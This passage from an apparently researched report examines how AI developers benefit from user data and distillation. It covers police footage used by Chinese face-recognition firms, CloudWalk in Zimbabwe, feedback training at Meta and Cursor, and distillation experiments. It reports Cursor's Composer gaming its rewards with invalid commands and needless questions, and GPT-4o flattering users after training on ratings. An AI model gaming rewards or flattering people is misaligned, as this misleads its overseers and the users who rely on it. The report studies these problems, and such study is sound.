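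So the leader's output had some value to the smaller company, which could still do without it. The figure covers one fairly simple feature, and the company's algorithm could adjust to the loss. A company that distils a language model can copy whole explanations and programs, which contain much more of the leader's work than a few suggested words do.

### Police cameras and Chinese face-recognition firms

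The search studies measure how data improves the product that collected it, but Kai-Fu Lee's claim about China's data was broader. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested part of his claim by asking whether data that firms get while working for the Chinese police helps them develop products for other customers.

A face-recognition system needs many images of the same people from different angles and in different light. Chinese police forces have such images in their street-camera footage, and firms can gain access to the footage by winning a contract to analyse it. In August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province contracted for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm could use what it learns from such footage to build, for example, a system that tracks shoppers around a store.

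Beraja and colleagues compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras per resident to firms whose first contract came from an area with few. Both groups gained money, a reputation and official contacts from working for the police, but the first group probably got more footage. If the study had compared firms with and without police contracts, it would have been hard to separate the effect of data from those other benefits.

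The researchers identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The first police contract came from a high-camera area for 387 firms and from a low-camera area for 532. They then counted the software products each firm registered with the government and used a neural network to sort them by intended customer.

Over the next three years, firms with contracts in high-camera areas released about 1.9 more commercial products than the other group, a 20% increase over what such firms typically produced before their contracts. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, so the police work had not crowded out the commercial work.

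By the study's estimates, firms in low-camera areas also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over the three years, compared with 7.7 for firms in high-camera areas. Only about a quarter of the increase in the high-camera group was therefore associated with the additional data. The rest was associated with having any police contract, which also provides some footage.

Police forces with more cameras may have chosen better firms or offered better contracts, which could also explain the result. The firms they hired were older and had already produced more software. But output had followed similar trends in both groups of firms before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for contract size and local wealth. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded firms working for governments in their home province, where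 political connections would matter most.

The study has no data on how much footage each firm received, so it uses the number of cameras as a proxy. It also counts products without measuring their accuracy or sales, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Still, the study is good evidence that data from one customer can help a firm serve others. All the police forces and firms were Chinese, so it doesn't show that a company gains in the same way from working abroad.

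### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

In 2018 one of these Chinese companies expected to get training data abroad that it lacked at home. Face-recognition software often worked badly on dark skin because its developers had trained it mostly on lighter faces. Foreign Policy's *Beijing's Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces* describes an MIT Media Lab test of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misjudged the gender of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but misjudged that of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time.

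CloudWalk Technology, a start-up in Guangzhou, signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government that spring. According to a report quoted in RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*, the company announced it as a "strategic cooperation framework agreement", which sounds more like a plan for later contracts than an order for equipment. The agreement covered financial services, security at airports and stations, and a national database of faces.

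According to Foreign Policy, Zimbabwe would also send CloudWalk data on millions of faces so that the company could train its software on darker skin. CloudWalk would not disclose the value of the deal, so the data's effect on the price is unknown. MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018), from a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, called the details of the government's agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the Chinese newspaper Global Times for its account of this one. A member of the group told Foreign Policy that people had not consented to this use of their data and that no Zimbabwean law protected it.

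It is much less clear what either side delivered. In May 2018 CloudWalk was still waiting for the government's database and was training on images it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The article cites a Global Times interview with Yao Zhiqiang, a director at the company's research centre. In July the agreement was on hold until after Zimbabwe's election.

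Later reports disagree. Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, says that CloudWalk was already collecting millions of people's voter-registration data for storage and processing in China. Biometric Update's 2022 article *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* says much the same in its headline, but its text, which relies on Global Voices, says only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters.

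*Capturing the Face*, Zheng's 2026 essay on Chinese face recognition in Africa, treats the transfer as real and reports that the US Treasury cited the data deal when it listed CloudWalk for sanctions in 2021. But the essay traces the key confirmation to a Global Times interview with Yao that the newspaper has since deleted. This appears to be the May 2018 interview, in which Yao said the company was still waiting for the database. If so, the best-known evidence for the transfer shows only that CloudWalk expected it.

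Some equipment seems to have arrived. Zheng cites research in which local people said that cameras with CloudWalk's technology were being used to watch opposition politicians, civil society leaders and people who discussed politics online. But CloudWalk hasn't explained what happened to any data it received or how it trained its software for darker skin.

Even a marked improvement in CloudWalk's accuracy on African faces would not prove that foreign data caused it. The company had its own images, and its system measures the shape of a face as well as photographing it, which makes skin colour less important. The case is good evidence that a company saw foreign data as part of what it would gain from a sale, but not that the data improved its product.

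### From clicks and faces to conversations

AI companies learn less from each use of a language model than search companies learn from a click. Somebody who skips two results and clicks the third has compared a few options, and the next person to type the same query will probably want the same page. If somebody asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, reads a confident answer, writes "thanks" and leaves, the company learns that the user was satisfied, but not whether the answer was right. If the user leaves without replying, the company doesn't even know whether the user was satisfied. The Brazilian programmer's session was more useful because a test showed that the first repair had failed, but most conversations don't include a test.

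Language models also depend less on earlier users having asked the same question. Cliqz did badly on rare queries because it had few clicks to count, even though it also used clicks from similar queries. A language model can often answer a question nobody has asked before by drawing on what it learned from books, websites and code. The search studies therefore probably overstate how much a developer needs user data for ordinary questions in English. They may be a better guide to languages and subjects with little written material for a model to learn from.

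In the face-recognition study, police footage was valuable because firms could train on it directly, whether or not anybody rated their software. For a language-model developer, the closest equivalent would be a foreign hospital's medical notes or a tax office's letters, together with permission to train on them. The usual business terms would not give the developer that permission, but a government could grant it in exchange for a lower price, much as Zimbabwe reportedly planned to do. A few such agreements might provide more useful training data than millions of casual conversations.

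## What developers of language models gain from their own users, at home and abroad

Developers of language models regularly train on their users' behavior, and several have reported how much this helped. Most of the reported gains are in a model's tone, timing or handling of one kind of question. None of the reports gives separate results for foreign and domestic users.

### From a conversation to a new model

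Suppose OpenAI wants to learn from the Brazilian programmer's session and millions like it. It first excludes users who have opted out, and says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in the remaining conversations. It then needs a sign of whether each answer was good. The programmer's thumbs-up is clear, but most people never click it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list other signs, such as whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day, and the mood of the user's next message. These signs are more common but harder to interpret.

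Users can only rate answers they have seen, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react to a new answer. The reward model scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the developer usually adds scores for other qualities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answer.

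The developer then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people still using the old one. Having many users helps even if the developer never trains on their conversations, because only large tests can detect small improvements.

### What the companies may keep

How much of this material a developer can use depends on its policies and its users' choices. The table compares the rules of OpenAI and DeepSeek with those in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

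| | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, "to a minimal extent", unless the user opts out |
| How long it keeps them | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions | Five years with permission to train, 30 days without | No fixed limit, but generally while the account exists |
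| Training on business and API customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | No, apart from feedback the customer sends | No general exclusion |

When a user rates an answer, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation, as OpenAI may. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps rated conversations for up to five years and separates them from the user's identity before using them.

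The policies differ most for business customers. OpenAI invites them to share feedback, test data or API traffic, but does not train on their data unless they agree. DeepSeek's general terms cover the API and allow the company to use inputs and outputs to improve its technology. Its separate API terms contain no promise to exclude customers' data from this use. A Kenyan company that builds an app on DeepSeek's API might therefore supply training data without intending to.

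None of these policies limits training to users in the developer's own country. DeepSeek states its legal grounds for training on data from people in Europe.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a closely watched ranking, and the companies whose models take part receive some of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with these companies on the site.

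To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of examples. Each copy then answered 500 difficult English requests written by Arena users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the copy's answers against those of a Llama model of similar size.

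The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, roughly matching Llama on this test. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

The gains from Arena data shrank quickly. The first 50,000 or so Arena examples raised the win rate by 19 points, and the next 67,000 raised it by 7. These figures are only a rough measure of what extra data adds, because each copy trained on about 166,000 examples in total, and each Arena example replaced one from Cohere's collection.

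Some of the improvement probably came from practising on questions much like those in the test. Arena users repeat themselves and each other, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The Arena examples also came from contests between models, so the copies may have learned from other models' answers as well as from users' requests and votes, in which case part of the gain would come from distillation.

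### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Meta's study comes closer to showing what a large chatbot company can do with its own users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received a heart.

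The reward model could give Meta a good idea of how users would react to a new version of the chatbot before its release. Across ten earlier versions, the average score it gave each version's answers to a fixed set of 10,000 requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once users tried that version.

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a Llama model using scores for helpfulness and safety. Two versions also learned from the heart score, which had a low weight in the moderate version and a higher one in the aggressive version. In an A/B test with at least a million requests per version, users gave the moderate version 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without the heart score, and the aggressive version 28% more.

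The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 answers. The 9.7% result for the moderate version is less certain than it looks. Meta assigned people to versions but calculated the margin of error as if every request came from a different person. One person may give dozens of hearts, so the true margin is wider. Even with Meta's narrower margin, the result only just passed the usual test of significance.

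Users mainly rewarded cheerfulness. The new versions used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual company. The moderate version was 4% less helpful and the aggressive version 16% less, as measured by the helpfulness reward model. Because people often give a heart as they leave, the aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every message. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The heart reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

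A company far smaller than Meta could have gathered the study's 100,000 hearts. At one heart per thousand answers, that takes about 100 million answers, or ten days for a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day. Meta did not test how the results change with more or fewer hearts.

### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Programmers give feedback much more often than chat users do. Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor that suggests the next change as the user types. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported that the system was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

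Cursor turned these choices into a reward. In its simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

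The model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed as much as before, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which matters in a tool people use all day but isn't evidence that the model had become much better at programming.

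Cursor's method needs a steady supply of users. The calculation that updates the model works properly only with users' choices about the current version's suggestions, so after every update the company has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took one and a half to two hours. A rival that bought a year-old log of accepted suggestions would probably learn much less from it than Cursor did when the log was new.

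By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs standard tests to check that it hasn't got worse, and releases the result. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

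Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been throwing out training examples in which the model gave its tools an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it started asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

Meta and Cursor were reporting on their own products, and both had reason to publish flattering results. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and it didn't say whether its new Tab model differed from the old one in other ways. Still, an improvement of 2% or 3% from one round of training could add up if a company can repeat it several times a day. Neither Cursor post shows how long the gains continue before they level off.

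### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot worse, partly because of users' ratings. ChatGPT began to flatter people, agree with their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree. The company did not publish an estimate of how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

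Testing on users did not reveal the problem. The people who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but a test that counts thumbs-up clicks is a poor check on a model that OpenAI has just trained to get them. Most of OpenAI's other test results also looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

More users would not have solved this, because if people reward flattery, more ratings only measure more precisely how much they like it. To tell when the ratings are misleading, a developer also needs expert reviewers or objective tests, like the one that the Brazilian programmer's first repair failed.

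### Who uses American and Chinese models

American companies have far more consumers to learn from than Chinese companies do. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a report for the research institute RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) compared American and Chinese chatbots using website traffic from 135 countries. They estimate that monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to 8.2 billion in August 2025, when about 93% went to American services. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but had fallen by roughly half by August.

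The balance seems to have stayed about the same since. Ermut's *LLM Market Share*, last updated in October 2026, puts American services at between 90% and 95% of web visits in each of the four months it covers.

By Ermut's count, Chinese models had about 7% of web visits in November 2025 but 51% of software developers' usage, excluding customers who connected their own accounts with a model's maker. Chinese models also rank highly on OpenRouter, which ranks models by tokens. Five of its top nine models were Chinese in one week of March 2026, according to Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (2026). Two weeks later, the top six were all Chinese, with a free version of Alibaba's Qwen in first place, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026).

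These rankings are a poor guide to worldwide use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "kinda misleading", because most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Revenue shares are very different. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together took about 60% of the revenue in Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, while the five Chinese companies listed by name took less than 12% and DeepSeek took 0.2%.

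Most of these figures combine foreign and domestic use, so estimates for single countries show more clearly where Chinese developers have foreign users. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia (Euronews, 2026). Microsoft (2026) also found DeepSeek spreading quickly across Africa, helped by promotion and partnerships with companies such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Microsoft sells competing AI services and has an interest in how governments see this competition. The pattern is still plausible, because OpenAI doesn't serve Russia or Iran and a free chatbot appeals to people with little money to spend on one.

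If these users' conversations help DeepSeek, they probably help most with Russian and with African languages. DeepSeek could collect more data than OpenAI on how people ask for help in Amharic, for example, despite having a small fraction of OpenAI's users.

### What a downloaded model returns

Website traffic counts leave out a large part of how Chinese models spread abroad. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that they don't include organisations that download an open model and run it themselves. The developer's logs don't record this use either, because the model runs on the organisation's own machines.

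*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. An adaptation is a new model made by training an existing one further, for instance on legal documents or a particular language. Most people who download a model never publish an adaptation, so this share measures which models builders prefer, not how much people use each one.

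When a company builds on another developer's open model, the company receives the feedback from its own users. Cursor made Composer by specialising an open model with its users' sessions, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. According to a statement quoted on the forum Hacker News, the base of one version was Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor, rather than Moonshot, received the record of which edits programmers kept.

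The developer of an open model can still benefit from outsiders' improvements. In a 2024 essay discussed by Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that a broad community would help to improve Meta's models. Outsiders may publish fixes or ways to make a model run faster, and Alibaba can study any adaptation of Qwen that developers post online. But it can't see the adaptations that companies keep private, which probably include many of the most valuable ones. Meta later moved away from open releases, which suggests that it didn't think outside help was worth what it was giving away. By April 2026 it was planning to offer open versions of its next models "eventually".

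The reputation a developer gains from releasing open weights may help it more than the fixes do. R1 came with open weights, and visits to Chinese chatbots rose by 460% in the two months after its release, according to RAND. Many of those visitors used DeepSeek's own website, where the company does record what they type. Offering a model as a free download can therefore bring in users whose data the developer keeps, although R1's low price and strong test results would have attracted attention anyway.

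Developers can also train their own models on the answers of open models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital. Sequoia believes that whoever supplies the most popular open models will have a lasting advantage, because other companies will build their products, tests and training data around them. Those companies would then depend on the supplier even if it received no user data from them. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American developers to sell one another the right to train on their models' answers, so it has reason to stress this danger.

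### The missing measurement of foreign users' data

No published study appears to have measured how much foreign users' data improves a language model. OpenAI says that shared conversations improve its models' general capabilities, and Anthropic told users in 2025 that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. Neither company quantified the improvement or distinguished domestic from foreign users.

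None of the published experiments measured the gains from domestic and foreign users separately. The share of Chatbot Arena requests not in English rose from about 24% in April 2023 to about 44% in January 2025, so much of its data probably came from people outside the United States. But Singh and colleagues tested their models only on requests in English. Meta broke down its results by what people used the chatbot for, not by where they lived. Cursor published a single figure for all its users.

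A large developer could fairly easily run the missing experiment on what foreign users' conversations add to a model. It would train one copy of the model on conversations from all its users and another on the same number of conversations from domestic users alone, then test both in many languages. OpenAI or Anthropic may well have done this privately. Publishing the result would show competitors which markets are worth having and draw attention to how the company uses foreigners' conversations.

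Outsiders can't replace such an experiment by comparing how well chatbots work in different languages. If they found that chatbots work best in the languages with the most users, they still wouldn't know whether the users' data had improved the chatbots. A chatbot might have many users in Indonesia because it was already good at Indonesian. Wang and Siler-Evans treat a model's ability in many languages as one possible reason why people adopt it.

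Existing studies give some reason to expect a modest, local benefit. Meta's model learned from users' reactions what they enjoy, and Cursor's model learned when programmers want a suggestion. A model would presumably learn from Indonesian users what Indonesians want, which would help a company win customers in Indonesia. Those users' ratings seem less likely to help the company solve difficult mathematics problems or invent better training methods. For tasks with a checkable result, such as the broken payment form, the user's country hardly matters, and a developer with many programmers at home already has plenty of similar cases.

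### Do Chinese developers distil because they lack users?

In the newsletter Interconnected in mid-2026, the technology writer Kevin Xu offered an explanation of distillation that starts from usage data. He had visited most of the leading Chinese developers, and he divided them into two groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent companies. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi each develop models inside a much larger business, which can supply data from shopping, video, messaging or phones.

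Anthropic had accused the three independents of distillation that February, but not the others. Xu thought the independents used distillation as a shortcut because they were short of good data. The large companies needed it less because they had data of their own, much as Google can train its Gemini models on material from YouTube. Xu concluded that blocking distillation would hurt the independents temporarily and leave the large companies mostly unaffected.

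The main difficulty for Xu's argument is that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation as well. Xu had allowed that large companies might distil too, but thought Anthropic would already have named them if it had caught them. If the accusation is right, Alibaba distilled despite owning an enormous shopping business. Xu could reply that Alibaba needed the answers less than Moonshot did. Testing that would require knowing how much distillation improved each company's models, which can't be learned from the accusations alone.

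The independents also have their own users. Moonshot may train on conversations with its chatbot, according to Kimi's *Data Usage and Sharing*, and DeepSeek is one of the most widely used chatbots outside the United States. The 7% of web visits that went to Chinese services in August 2025 amounted to more than 500 million visits. If each visit produced one answer, and people gave hearts at the same rate as users of Meta's chatbot, these services would receive over 500,000 hearts a month, about five times as many as Meta used. The smaller services would get only a fraction of these, but a shortage of ratings seems unlikely to be DeepSeek's main problem.

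The independents may lack a different kind of data. Xu reports that they want records of a strong model's reasoning, which chatbot ratings and shopping records don't contain. American developers pay specialist companies such as Scale and Surge to have engineers and consultants write and grade difficult examples. Xu found no comparable industry in China, where one team tried local suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor. On this account, distillation replaces paid experts more than it replaces users, which would explain why a company with as many customers as Alibaba might still want Claude's answers.

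A shortage of computing power could also explain why the independents distil. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer that lacks the computing power to let its own model make millions of attempts at hard problems has good reason to collect solutions from another developer's model. Xu thinks a Chinese industry of data suppliers would be easy to build once there is demand, and that the independents would then have much less need to distil. But if computing power is the real constraint, they would keep distilling even with excellent data suppliers, at least until they could get more chips.

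## Experiments in training one model on another's answers

A developer short of expert answers or computing power may be able to compensate by training on a stronger model's output. Controlled experiments have measured how much this helps. In 2023, small models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to sound like ChatGPT but hardly became more capable. In 2025, models trained on the worked solutions of DeepSeek's R1 came close to R1 in competition mathematics.

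### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version of this formula with an adjustable setting, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

Here zᵢ is a token's score and pᵢ is its probability. In the example about the capital of Australia, suppose the teacher gives Canberra a score of 8, Sydney 5 and "banana" 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4, they are 62%, 29% and 8%. The order stays the same, but the smaller probabilities are large enough to affect the student's training.

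The student calculates its own probabilities, q, at the same temperature. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

which reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

In one experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network for reading handwritten digits made 67 errors on a test. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. Another small network trained to match those probabilities never saw a 3 during training. After the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3.

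A customer of a closed service usually sees only the text that the teacher wrote. For each token, the quantity to reduce is then just

−log q(the token the teacher chose)

With enough samples, this method gives the same result as matching the probabilities at a temperature of 1. But the teacher would write "Sydney" only about once in 21 answers and "banana" about once in 3,000, so the student needs far more examples to learn the same thing.

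Neither method trains the student on its own writing. When people use the student, it has to continue from whatever it has already written, including its mistakes, and this is how the small departures that Taboga described add up over a long task. On-policy distillation addresses the problem by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it. A common version gives each token the reward

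log p(token) − log q(token)

where p is the probability the teacher would have given that token and q is the student's. If the student wrote "Sydney" with a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 4.7%, the reward is about −2.1, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one mark for a whole answer.

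| Method | Text used in training | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Any suitable text | The probability of every possible token |
| Training on text | The teacher's answers | The answers, preferably with reasoning traces |
| On-policy distillation | The student's attempts | The probability of each token the student wrote |

An open-weight model can serve as a teacher in all three ways. A closed service normally permits only the second, although a customer can also ask the model to grade or correct an attempt in words.

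### Copying ChatGPT's style in 2023

In the early experiments with ChatGPT, researchers trained models on text alone. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. Most of their training data came from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so they could collect those conversations without sending requests to OpenAI.

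The students seemed excellent at first. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The students had also picked up ChatGPT's habits. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%.

However, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers, fell from 17% to 10% after training on the broad mix of conversations. ChatGPT scored 31%. Starting from a larger base model improved the students' scores on this and the other benchmarks, but adding more conversations made little difference.

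Training a model to imitate ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions. After training on these pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22% on Natural Questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 27%, which closed most of its gap to ChatGPT.

The researchers concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. A company with a much stronger base model would therefore have little to fear from imitators. They allowed that a far larger and more varied collection of answers, or using the teacher model for reinforcement learning, might change this.

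The student models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the models they started from. This is a partial exception to Anthropic's warning that a model trained on Claude's answers won't have Claude's safety measures, though avoiding insults is a much weaker safeguard than reliably refusing dangerous requests.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek used much more text and included the teacher's reasoning. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning problems. For those, it had the model make several attempts and kept only the correct ones. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as many as in the largest 2023 collection.

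DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the four Qwen students and their teacher. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
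| 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The largest Qwen student was between 7 and 10 points behind R1 on all three tests. The smallest was 51 points behind on AIME but still did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion, so size was not the only thing that mattered.

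DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and was 17 points behind it on LiveCodeBench. For a model of this size, learning from R1's solutions worked much better than finding solutions by trial and error, and the company says it also took far less computing power. That comparison excludes the computing power used to train R1. The developer of a student model avoids that step only if someone else has already done it.

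### A thousand examples or a million

A small set of good examples can greatly improve a model. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models write reasoning traces and answers for 59,000 questions. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly written, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

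The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue past the point where it would have stopped. Its Gemini teacher scored 60.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model went from 8 correct answers to 15 and then 17, while the teacher got 18. A different set of problems could easily have put the student ahead of the teacher, but the improvement over the starting model is harder to attribute to luck.

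Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Only 54% of the traces in the smaller set ended in a correct answer. The student can't have learned much new mathematics from so few examples with so many errors. More likely, it learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps, using mathematics it had already learned in pre-training.

For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find what makes a good set of training examples. Each time, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, usually on 31,600 examples, and changed one part of the recipe. Removing wrong answers did not help significantly, which fits the result from *s1*. Asking the teacher to answer the same question up to 16 times did help, because it produced more training data from the same questions.

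With R1 as the teacher and the same number of examples, the student's average score on programming tests ranged from 7.0% to 27.5%, depending on where the programming questions came from. The number of answers a rival has collected is therefore a poor measure of how much its model improved.

Guha and colleagues used their best recipe to produce 1.2 million examples. Training on these raised the student's average score across twelve tests from 24.0% to 55.3%. The outside team's better recipe produced a considerably stronger student than that of R1's own developer, DeepSeek, whose student of the same size (7 billion parameters) averaged 42.9% on the same tests.

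### When the provider hides the reasoning

Most of these student models were trained on complete reasoning traces. DeepSeek had its teacher's traces because it owned the model, and the Gemini model used in *s1* made its traces visible to customers. Many providers now show only an answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning. Two studies from 2026 tested how much withholding the full traces reduces what a student model can learn.

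In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 questions that R1 had answered. They varied how much of R1's work the training data contained. Their tests included JEEBench, which has difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and MATH500, which has competition mathematics.

| What the student trained on | JEEBench | MATH500 |
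|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 28.3% | 71.2% |
| Answers only | 21.6% | 61.0% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 63.0% |
| Answers and full traces | 43.7% | 72.2% |

Training on R1's answers without the traces made the student worse, and summaries helped only a little. One likely reason is that a finished solution leaves out most of the work, so the student learns to write conclusions it can't yet reach in so few steps. Zhang and colleagues also think this Qwen model's developer had already tuned it for problems like those in MATH500, in which case almost any further training could hurt its score there.

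Training on a commercial model's own summaries did even more harm. The same student scored 27.6% on JEEBench after training on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but only 1.6% after training on those answers together with the summaries OpenAI provides.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a similar effect in smaller student models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on full traces, but only 6.1% after training on final answers alone. The final answer to a school problem may be just a number, which gives a student model even less to learn from than a written solution.

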